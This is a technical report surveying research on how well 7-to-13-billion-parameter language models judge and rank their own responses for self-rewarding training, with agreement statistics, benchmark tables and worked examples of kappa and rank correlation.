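# How reliable 7B-to-13B language models are as judges of their own responses

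## How a language model judges its own responses

A language model that is given a question and marking instructions can grade an answer or pick the better of two. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM (large language model) judge. They use judges to compare chatbots, filter training data and supply the preferences from which newer models learn, all of which once required paid human raters. In self-judging, a model grades its own responses, and its developers then train it on those grades. Correct grades improve the model with few or no human labels, but wrong grades teach it to write worse responses.

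The accuracy of the grades depends a good deal on the model. In this report, a small judge is a model with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model of this size is small by current standards but large enough to hold a conversation and follow a marking scheme.

### From a prompt to a training pair

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version of the loop. Its experiments used Llama 2 70B, which is five to ten times the size of a 7B-to-13B judge, but the steps are the same at any size.

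Given a prompt such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", the model writes four responses, choosing words with some randomness so that the responses differ. The same model then receives a grading prompt containing the question, one of the responses and a five-point rubric. A response earns one point for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for usefully answering its basic elements, a fourth for being clear, direct and well organised, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of at most 100 words and ends with the score in a fixed format that a short program can extract. Yuan and colleagues graded each response three times and averaged the results, because the scores varied between attempts.

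Suppose four responses to a prompt have average scores of 4.0, 3.3, 4.7 and 4.0. The response with 4.7 is labeled "chosen" and the one with 3.3 "rejected", and together with the prompt they form a preference pair. The two responses with 4.0 are not used. If the highest and lowest scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.

A model can also judge responses by written principles instead of a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes an older method that does this, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles. The model then receives one of them with two responses, labelled A and B, and picks the response that fits the principle better. With early models, researchers checked whether "A" or "B" had the higher probability as the next word. Now the model more commonly explains its reasoning before choosing.

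The last step is training, usually by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, DPO compares the probability the model gives each response with the probability given by a frozen copy from before training. Training widens the gap in favour of the chosen response, and one setting controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. Standard DPO ignores the size of the difference between the model's own scores, so a pair graded 5 against 1 carries the same label as a pair graded 4 against 3.7. DPO also makes larger updates on pairs where the model's ordering disagrees with the label, so if the label is wrong, a model that orders the responses correctly is trained more strongly towards the worse one.

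### Why use a model this small

The usual first reason for using a language model as a judge is price. Lambert puts a single human preference label at about $1 or more, and a label from GPT-4o, a large commercial model, at under one cent. Small models cost even less. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices of $0.20 per million input tokens for Qwen 3 8B and $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 (a token is a word or a piece of one). At those prices, grading four responses to each of 15,000 prompts, with 1,000 input tokens per grading, would cost $12 with the small model and $300 with the large one, excluding the cost of generating written justifications. Human labels for 15,000 pairs would cost at least $15,000.

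So price is a strong argument against human raters but a weaker one against large judges, at least for a single round of training. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) treats the cost of a commercial judge as a bottleneck above 10,000 judgments. That threshold seems low at these prices, though long written reasoning and many repeated rounds would make cost a bottleneck sooner. The paper's other reasons for avoiding commercial judges apply at any scale. Using one means sending data outside the organisation's network, which some organisations are not allowed to do; its owner can change the model without notice, which breaks comparisons over time; and every verdict has to wait for a remote server. A small judge run locally avoids these problems. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26, so either fits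 on one data-centre graphics processor.

In self-judging there is a simpler reason still. Someone who trains an 8-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts has an 8-billion-parameter judge by construction.

Using a model to judge its own responses reduces the need for human labels but seldom eliminates it. Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 instruction examples written by people and 1,630 grading examples that they had checked against human rankings. The model's labels also have different flaws from human ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more pairs reduces the effect of noise but not of bias, so the model learns the bias.

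Models in this size class have changed quickly. Early ones included Meta's Llama 2 and Vicuna, both available in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Researchers made Vicuna by training Llama models on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B followed in 2024, then Qwen 3 8B in 2025 and, more recently, Qwen3.5-9B. These models have little in common besides their similar parameter counts. When Laddha and colleagues had judges mark answers as correct or incorrect given the answer key, Phi-4-mini, with only 3.8 billion parameters, was right 88.2% of the time in its better setting, compared with 86.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 86.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 89.0% for Qwen3-8B. A result for Vicuna-13B from 2023 is therefore poor evidence about an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025.

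### Scores and comparisons

Yuan and colleagues used pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades one response at a time. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two responses, sometimes with the option of a tie. Pointwise scoring requires fewer judgments. Four responses need four gradings but six pairwise comparisons, or twelve if the judge compares each pair in both orders. Each pair should be compared in both orders because many judges favour a response for its place in the prompt (position bias).

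Scoring responses and comparing them directly can also give different impressions of the same responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) covers two small commercial models from OpenAI, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their scores out of ten differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on average between responses, and neither model scored one side significantly higher overall. When asked to compare the same responses, the models still picked winners, but on many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. A forced choice always produces a preference pair, even when the model has no real preference. Scoring has the opposite problem, because many responses tie on a five-point scale and the scores no longer show real differences between them.

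### Measuring a judge

A judge's parse rate is the share of its outputs from which a program can extract a verdict. Recent small judges rarely have trouble with this. Laddha and colleagues could read a verdict from at least 99.7% of outputs by Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports a parse rate of at least 99.8% for Qwen3.5-9B in all five scoring formats tested. Failures are more common in smaller models. Llama 3.2 1B, limited to ten tokens, gave no readable verdict about 6% of the time.

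Agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches a reference verdict. The reference may come from people or from a stronger model, and the two are easy to confuse. Gondara and colleagues measured their judges against scores from GPT-4, so they avoid the word "accuracy."

Raw agreement flatters a judge, since guessing also produces matches. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

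When two labels are equally common, a judge can be expected to agree with the reference on half the items by chance. Kappa corrects for this. A judge that agrees on 81% of items has a kappa of (0.81 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.62, and one that agrees on 64.5% has a kappa of 0.29. The correction is larger when the labels are uneven. If 90% of responses are acceptable and the judge accepts every response, agreement is 90% but kappa is 0.

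The conversion works only if both figures cover the same items. Norman and colleagues follow a common practice and leave ties out of raw agreement on test sets where people could declare them, so the formula above cannot convert that percentage to kappa.

For scores and rankings, researchers use rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of responses. If people rank four responses A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's correlation, which uses the distance between ranks, gives 0.80. Both measures give the ranking B, A, C, D the same score as A, C, B, D, but the two rankings affect the training data differently. When the preference pair is made from the top- and bottom-ranked responses, A, C,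 B, D still produces the correct pair, A over D, while B, A, C, D produces B over D, so the model learns from its second-best response.

A judge's scores can also correlate highly with reference labels for reasons that don't help it select the best response. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all responses, but at 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Some prompts get better responses than others from every model, and a judge that detects this difference has a higher overall correlation. This doesn't help in the self-judging loop, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

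Three public test sets supply many of the published figures:

- MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn conversations in eight categories, and its reference labels are the verdicts of human experts who compared pairs of model responses.
- RewardBench has nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a response marked chosen and one marked rejected; the labels come with the pairs, fixed when its makers assembled the set.
- JudgeBench, in the version that Norman and colleagues used, has 350 items on which one response is objectively correct and the other is not, so its labels record correctness and not taste.

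Results on MT-Bench are not always based on human judgments. Laddha and colleagues used its conversations, but took their reference scores from two much larger models, with 120 and 397 billion parameters.

### Repeating, agreeing and improving

A published claim that a judge is "reliable" can mean that it gives the same verdict when it judges the same response again, that its verdicts match people's, or that a model trained on its verdicts improves. Evidence that a judge is reliable in one of these senses is weak evidence that it is reliable in the others.

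A judge can be highly repeatable and still often be wrong, as Qwen 3 8B shows. Norman and colleagues ran 17 judges several times over the same MT-Bench items, with the randomness turned off, and Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet when they swapped the order of the two responses, it changed its verdict on 19% of the items. On JudgeBench it matched the correct label 64.5% of the time, which gives the kappa of 0.29 worked out above and places it third from the bottom among 21 judges. High repeatability doesn't rule out such errors, because a judge that always chose the first response would also be perfectly repeatable. Averaging several gradings, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces random variation but does not remove consistent errors.

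It is harder to test whether closer agreement leads to better training, because that requires training models. Gondara and colleagues trained 66. They had a large judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, pick responses from a pool using five judging formats, then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each selection. Models trained on the selected responses generally did better than models trained on randomly chosen ones. The formats differed clearly in how well they matched the GPT-4 reference. The judge's top pick was among the best responses for 61% of prompts with a 0–100 scale and for 50% with a plain accept or reject. But no format produced a detectably better model than another.

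The experiment cannot establish that moderate agreement is enough and that more agreement adds no benefit, although its result is consistent with that. It would probably have missed differences in win rate below 3 to 5 percentage points, and Gondara and colleagues warn against reading the result as equivalence. The experiment also differs from self-judging in ways that probably made the task easier. The pool held responses from many different models, which vary more in quality than four attempts by the same model, and the training consisted of imitating good responses, without using rejected ones as negative examples.

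## How often small judges agree with human raters

In one recent test, a small judge matched human raters on 81% of comparisons. In another, small judges did little better than guessing. The two tests used different models, responses and rules for counting ties, all of which affect the result.

### Picking the better of two responses

The high figure comes from Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judges, only one of them small (Qwen 3 8B). They gave every judge the same pairwise instruction. For models that normally reason at length before answering, they turned the reasoning off or kept it short if they could. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. The table shows six of the judges' agreement with the reference label, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

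| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% (0.41) | 64.5% (0.29) | 82.9% (0.62) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% (0.40) | 67.6% (0.33) | 83.1% (0.62) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (0.47) | 66.4% (0.28) | 89.2% (0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% (0.45) | 66.7% (0.31) | 88.3% (0.75) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (0.49) | 95.6% (0.88) | 94.3% (0.88) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (0.51) | 96.4% (0.84) | 95.6% (0.90) |

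Of the three test sets, MT-Bench most directly tests agreement with people. Qwen 3 8B came within about four percentage points of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached 85.1%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because all 21 judges scored between 78.8% and 85.1%, even though their scores differ enormously on the other two test sets. The likely reason for the narrow range is that experts differ in their preferences, which would keep any judge from scoring much above 85%.

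On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B scored 64.5%, about 32 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge has to work out for itself which of two responses is correct, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, so guessing would score 50%. With only 350 items, Qwen 3 8B's score has a margin of error of about five points either way, so this test can't distinguish it from Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-4o. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the weakness, because Llama 3.3 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters and had the same problem. Switching off the reasoning may also have lowered Qwen 3 8B's score.

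On RewardBench, which is easier, Qwen 3 8B ranked last of the 21 judges. It chose the wrong response in 17% of pairs, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If those rates carried over to training data, Qwen 3 8B would reverse about four times as many preference pairs as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Why 81% agreement became a kappa of 0.41

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two MT-Bench figures to chance correction, but it can explain only about half of the gap. If the two responses win equally often, 81% agreement converts to a kappa of 0.62. If ties are a third, equally common label, chance agreement falls from a half to a third and kappa rises to 0.72. Chance correction alone would turn 81% agreement into a kappa of 0.41 only if chance agreement were 68%. That would require very uneven labels, but the paper describes MT-Bench's labels as balanced.

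The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 81% figure excludes. The kappa appears to include ties as a third label, so it counts as a disagreement any case where the judge picked a winner and the expert chose a tie.

Suppose the experts call 20 of 100 comparisons ties and split the other 80 evenly between the two responses. A judge that never declares a tie, and matches the experts on 81% of those 80, agrees with them on about 65 of the 100. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is (0.648 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.41, the published value for Qwen 3 8B. The true share of ties may differ from 20%, but the example shows that ties can account for the gap. On JudgeBench, which has no ties, chance correction alone gives the published kappa.

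For building preference pairs, the 81% figure (about 0.62 after correcting for chance) is probably the more useful of the two. When two responses are equally good, picking a winner adds a pair with no information about quality. This wastes some training but does little harm, unless the judge breaks ties by something irrelevant, such as length.

### Judging by relevance, truthfulness or safety

A judge that follows a written principle, as in Constitutional AI, has to compare responses on one quality at a time. Agreement with human raters on overall preference doesn't show that a judge can do this, because one response can be more truthful than another but less pleasant to read.

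*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested how often model judges agree with human raters on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, one annotator chose the better response or marked a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and a colleague reviewed the work. The 1,242 English pairs came from five models' responses to 125 instructions. Twelve model judges compared the same pairs, giving all five verdicts in one reply.

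The main measure is macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. For each label (A, B or tie), F1 combines how often the judge was right when it chose that label with how often it chose the label when the annotators did. Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A missing or unreadable verdict counts as an error.

Averaged over the languages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.8 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.2. The best judge, Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.4. Giving every pair the most common label for its language and criterion would have scored 28.3, more than either small judge. However, only 73.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts and 74.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's could be parsed, so their averages reflect both poor judgment and poor formatting.

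#### Unreadable verdicts and wrong ones

The two can be separated in the English results because Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt. The table gives each judge's parse rate in English, with macro-F1 in brackets.

| Judge | First prompt | Second prompt (used for the main results) | Third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% (31.6) | 31.3% (12.0) | 20.6% (9.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.1% (21.2) | 69.0% (20.2) | 97.9% (24.4) |
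| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% (40.3) | 100.0% (42.5) | 99.9% (40.5) |

Qwen2.5-7B's score depended mostly on the prompt. With the first prompt, it gave a readable verdict almost every time and had a macro-F1 of 31.6. With the second, it gave one less than a third of the time, and its macro-F1 fell to 12.0. The second prompt showed the choices as "A/B/Tie" on each line of the required output format, where the first had the placeholder "selected response". Some judges copied the list of choices without picking one, and the parser rejected those answers, which may partly explain the lower score.

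The second prompt was chosen as the main English prompt by a vote. Each judge's vote on each criterion went to the prompt with the best score among parsable verdicts, so prompts were not penalized for unparsable output. A developer who checked the parse rate on a few dozen examples would have noticed the problem and changed the prompt. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, both small models almost always gave parsable verdicts.

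With the third prompt, 97.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts were readable, but its macro-F1 was only 24.4, so its low score mostly reflects disagreement with the annotators rather than unreadable verdicts.

Discarding the unreadable verdicts under the main English prompt leads to a similar conclusion. Of the rest, Qwen2.5-7B matched the annotator on 29% and Llama 3.1 8B on 31%, while picking A, B or tie at random would match 33%. The low agreement probably has a lot to do with ties, which make up 59% of the English labels. The judges in the study declared ties far less often than people did.

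#### Results by criterion

The next table shows English macro-F1 by criterion, using whichever of the three prompts gave each judge its best average. The last column shows what a judge would score by choosing A, B or tie at random, calculated from the share of ties and assuming that A and B win equally often.

| Criterion | Pairs labelled a tie | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random choice |
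|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 52.4% | 24.9 | 30.6 | 44.3 | 32 |
| Naturalness | 46.5% | 28.4 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 33 |
| Truthfulness | 85.7% | 35.9 | 20.7 | 40.1 | 24 |
| Safety | 96.0% | 36.0 | 8.7 | 47.8 | 19 |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 33.0 | 33.2 | 42.0 | 32 |

Overall quality gives the clearest comparison because ties are rare, so a judge's reluctance to declare them has little effect on its score. Both small judges scored 33, about 1.5 points above random choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42, and the highest English score on this criterion under the main prompt was 46.1, from DeepSeek-V3, another very large model. The small judges therefore agreed with human raters barely more often than chance, while the large ones did modestly better.

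The safety row can't show whether a small judge can pick the safer response, because annotators saw a difference in safety in only 4% of the English pairs, about 50 in all. They also rejected any example in which a model refused to answer. The row does show how the judges handled ties, the pairs with no difference in safety. Llama 3.1 8B could have scored as low as it did only if it recognised no more than about a sixth of the ties and named a "safer" response in nearly all the others. Qwen2.5-7B did much better with the prompt that suited it, though its 36.0 is only slightly above the 32.6 it would have scored by always answering "tie".

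Truthfulness has the same pattern, with 86% ties. Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.7, below the 30.8 for always answering "tie", and Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.9.

If a developer training a model on written principles has a small judge pick the more truthful or less harmful response from ordinary pairs, most of the labels will record differences that people don't see. To avoid this, the judge needs a tie option and has to use it, or the prompts need to draw out harmful or false responses often enough to make the comparison meaningful.

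Relevance should be the easiest principle to apply, since it mostly means checking whether the response does what the user asked. Llama 3.1 8B showed some ability to judge it. Its score of 30.6 is below what random choice among the three labels would score, but above the score of about 21 for random choice between A and B with no ties.

#### Reasons for caution about the low scores

The labels in *PRIMEAPE* are an imperfect standard. Mikhailov and colleagues used one annotator per pair, so they could not measure how often two people would agree, and the highest score a judge could reach is unknown. The five best judges agreed with one another more (kappa 0.46) than with the annotators (0.28). The judges may share the same mistakes, or some of the annotators' choices may reflect personal preferences that other people don't share.

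The setup also made the task difficult for small models, which had to produce five verdicts in a fixed layout. In most languages, the main prompt forbade any other text. Asking for a short rationale with each verdict raised the scores of the weakest judges, mainly by making more of their verdicts readable. Putting each criterion in a separate request raised Qwen2.5-7B's parse rate across languages from 73.2% to 94.0%.

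One result suggests that models of this size need not score low. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, averaged 38.4 in English with the first prompt, ahead of GPT-5 (36.7) and DeepSeek-V3 (36.8) under the same prompt. With the main prompt, its average fell to 17.5, as almost half its verdicts became unreadable. One good result out of three prompts is weak evidence, but it suggests that the wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of small model.

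Qwen2.5-7B's 33 on overall quality and Qwen 3 8B's 81% on MT-Bench are hard to compare. Qwen 3 8B is a newer model, it gave one verdict at a time, and its 81% leaves out ties. The two sets also contain different responses, and some pairs are much easier to tell apart than others. No one appears to have run both models on both sets, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from progress between the two models.

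### Scores that repeat but don't match people's

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared pointwise scores from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with scores from nine human raters. The models and raters scored 300 responses to 100 questions, divided equally among factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Each rater scored every response from 0 to 100. Each model scored every response three times, using a rubric that described what a score in each range meant.

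The judges scored each response three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score every time for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores agreed much less closely with those of human raters. Tiwari measured this agreement mainly with Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
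|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three attempts | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with the human average | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 95% interval for the correlation | 0.15 to 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.49 |
| Average distance from the human score, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overscoring, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama 3 8B was more repeatable but less accurate as a judge. A correlation of 0.34 means the judge's scores account for about 12% of the variation in the human scores, and 0.28 means about 8%. Both judges also scored responses too high. Overscoring by a constant amount would not change the ranking of responses, but a developer who keeps every response above a fixed score could keep too many.

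Averaging repeated scores, as Yuan and colleagues did with a 70-billion-parameter model, would have made almost no difference here, because the three scores were nearly always identical. A second judge would not have been much of a check either, because the two judges probably share some errors. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.53, well above either judge's correlation with human raters.

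The overall figures hide large differences between kinds of question:

| Category | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Each correlation is calculated from 60 responses to 20 questions, so a difference of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. The gap between factual knowledge and writing is large enough in both judges to take seriously. The gap between the two judges in mathematics fits with Qwen2.5-7B being better at the subject, since a judge without an answer key can only check a result it could work out itself.

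#### How far to trust the study

This is a small study by one author, and nobody seems to have repeated it. All the responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and half were no longer than 77 characters. Most were presumably poor, and a judge that ranks poor answers badly may still rank a modern 8-billion-parameter model's answers well. Correlations also tend to be low for any judge when the responses are similar in quality.

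The human scores weaken that last objection. The nine raters correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, which is possible only if the responses differed in ways that all of them could see. But a correlation this high is also a reason for doubt, because people scoring open-ended text on a 100-point scale rarely agree so closely, even with shared, detailed instructions. The raters may have worked from a common answer key or discussed their scores, though the paper describes their ratings as independent. It gives few details about who they were or how they were trained.

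The paper also does not report the temperature at which the judges ran, which controls how random their output is. At a temperature of zero, near-perfect repetition would be expected and would be little evidence of how confident the judges were.

Tiwari also calculated correlations across all 300 responses together. A model judging its own responses only has to rank responses to the same question, and Landesberg's results show that a judge can be considerably worse at that than its overall correlation suggests. Tiwari had three responses to each question and could have measured how well they were ranked, but the paper does not report this.

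The main finding is believable despite these weaknesses, because Norman and colleagues found the same combination in Qwen 3 8B with a different method and much more data. The exact correlations are less trustworthy.

### Marking against a known answer

Small judges do much better when they have a correct answer to compare with. They then only have to decide whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, without having to know the answer themselves.

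Small models of two years ago had difficulty matching human marks even on trivia questions, where people agree closely with each other. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur et al., 2024) compared thirteen judges on this task, and only the largest and best came reasonably close to the human marks. Some smaller judges still ranked the nine models being tested fairly well, which a judge can do despite many mistakes if its error rate is similar for every model. In self-judging, the mistakes don't cancel in this way, because each verdict can become a training label.

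Newer small models have improved on this. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, the small judges had an answer key and were right 87% to 89% of the time. Qwen 3 8B, working without a key on JudgeBench, was right 64.5% of the time. The answer key probably explains a large part of the gap, though some of it may come from the different questions.

Longer answers can be broken up so that the judge still makes only simple comparisons. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) does this for factual questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as an artist's songs that were nominated for a particular award. A program splits the model's list into items and pairs each one with the most similar item in the reference list, based on shared words. The judge then receives one pair at a time and marks the model's item correct or incorrect. An item with no counterpart in the reference list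 is automatically marked wrong.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that judging the whole list at once agreed poorly with human evaluation. A judge that receives a complete list tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible, and so misses the invented ones. Their published scores come from GPT-OSS-120B, which is about ten times the size limit for a small judge, so they don't show how well an 8-billion-parameter judge would do. But in their method, the judge decides questions like whether "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots" are the same team, which is the kind of task that small judges handle best.

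### Which tasks suit a small judge

Small judges are best suited to marking factual answers against a reference. Their error rate of 11% to 13% on this task is substantial, but low enough to make them useful for filtering data or comparing models over many questions.

Developers can also reasonably use a recent model such as Qwen 3 8B to choose between two responses that people find clearly different, if they accept that about one verdict in five will be wrong. The case for older models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B is weaker, because they performed close to chance on overall quality in *PRIMEAPE*.

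Small judges are a poor choice for scoring writing or for deciding, without an answer key, which of two solutions to a difficult problem is correct. There is too little evidence to say whether they can identify the less harmful of two responses, but Llama 3.1 8B tends to pick one even when people see no difference, which is a reason for doubt.

Self-judging is most attractive for open-ended prompts, which have no reference answer, but those are mostly the tasks on which small judges agree least with people. A developer can get much more accurate verdicts by restricting the training prompts to questions with known answers, but someone then has to supply those answers. For many of these questions, such as arithmetic problems with a single numerical result, a simple program could mark the responses instead of a judge model.

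## Why a model's own responses are harder to rank, and what wrong rankings cost

Most of the agreement figures in the previous section come from comparing responses by different models. A self-judge has a harder task because its candidates all come from one model. Four such responses tend to be similar in style and quality, so the judge has fewer differences to rank them by. They also tend to share mistakes, and the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake can also keep the judge from noticing it. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will write "Sydney" in most of its responses and then, as judge, mark down the one with "Canberra".

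### Ten responses from one model

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, asked ten models trained for judging to find the best of ten responses by a single model. One response was the model's default, which it writes by always taking the most probable next word. The other nine involved some randomness. A judge scores 0 if its picks are as good as the default response and 1 if it always finds the best of the ten. Picking at random scores −0.193, because the default response is better than average.

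Six of the judges had between 7 and 12 billion parameters. The best, Skywork-Critic 8B, scored 0.039, and the worst, Themis 8B, scored −0.149. Three of the six scored below 0, so a developer would have done better using the default response than any of those three judges. The 70-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic scored 0.177. When the baseline is a random pick instead of the default response, the 8B version captured roughly 19% of the possible gain and the 70B version 31%.

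On RewardBench, the same two judges are only four percentage points apart. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because RewardBench pairs responses from different models, so a judge can often pick the right one by its formatting or style. Those clues are much weaker when the same model wrote all the responses.

Other models wrote the responses in this experiment, so it does not quite test self-judging. A model judging its own responses would also have the same gaps in knowledge as a judge that it had as a writer.

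### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

A judge can also seem better than it is because it can tell easy prompts from hard ones. Suppose an easy prompt gets two responses that deserve 8 and 9 out of ten, and a hard prompt gets two that deserve 2 and 3. If a judge scores the first two 9 and 8 and the other two 3 and 2, its scores correlate with the correct ones at 0.95, but it ranks the responses to each prompt in the wrong order, so both preference pairs would be wrong.

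In Landesberg's experiment, the correlation was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within a prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference labels and 74% in the judge's scores. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses to the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge had become no better at ranking the original responses.

The judge in that experiment was GPT-5. Landesberg then tried five others on 500 of the prompts:

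| Judge | Correlation across all responses | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain over a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

None of these judges is small. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, and the companies behind the other four have not published their sizes. Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4 to capture half the possible gain. Even the overall correlations that Tiwari reported for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B are below that.

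A pilot by Landesberg comes closer to self-judging. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the labels across all responses, but only 0.29 among responses to the same prompt. GPT-4.1-mini picked the best response 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The exact figures are unreliable with only 24 prompts, but they are consistent with the weak results that Zhou and colleagues found for responses from a single model.

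### Whether checking is easier than answering

Self-judging assumes that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this assumption by having models write several answers to a question and then pick the best. If it holds, the picked answers should be right more often than answers taken at random from the same set.

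The table shows how much picking changed the small models' scores. The first three columns are in percentage points, and the last is on a ten-point scale that GPT-4 scored.

| Model | School mathematics | Trivia | Truthfulness | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.6 | −16.9 | −4.7 | −0.09 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | +1.4 | +2.1 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
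| Llama 2 7B Chat | −2.8 | −0.1 | +1.4 | −0.13 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | −5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.14 |

None of the gains is statistically significant. Larger models did little better. Across all sizes, only 2 of 56 tests found a significant gain, and both gains were about two or three points. The large losses may be partly due to the scoring, because Jiang and colleagues counted a model as having picked its worst answer when it gave no readable choice.

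In the same experiment, the models were better at picking the right answer when Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers with more obvious ones, such as numbers 100 times too large or too small. So the models could follow the instruction to choose, but had trouble when the wrong answers were the kind they produce themselves.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the same ability as a difference in accuracy, which they call the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form:

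gap = accuracy of the responses the model accepts − accuracy of all its responses

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. As judge, it accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers but also 30 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 84 answers it accepts, 54 (64%) are correct, so the gap between its accuracy on accepted answers and its accuracy on all answers is 4 percentage points. If it accepted every answer, the gap would be 0.

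Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one method, the model wrote out its reasoning and then marked each response correct or incorrect. In another, it compared responses in pairs, and the winners advanced through five rounds of a knockout tournament. All the models were base models, which their developers had not yet trained to follow instructions.

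| Model | Accuracy before judging | Gap with written marking (points) | Gap with tournament (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.6% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.6% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 53.2% | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 61.0% | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 76.4% | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.7% | 2.5 | 2.2 |

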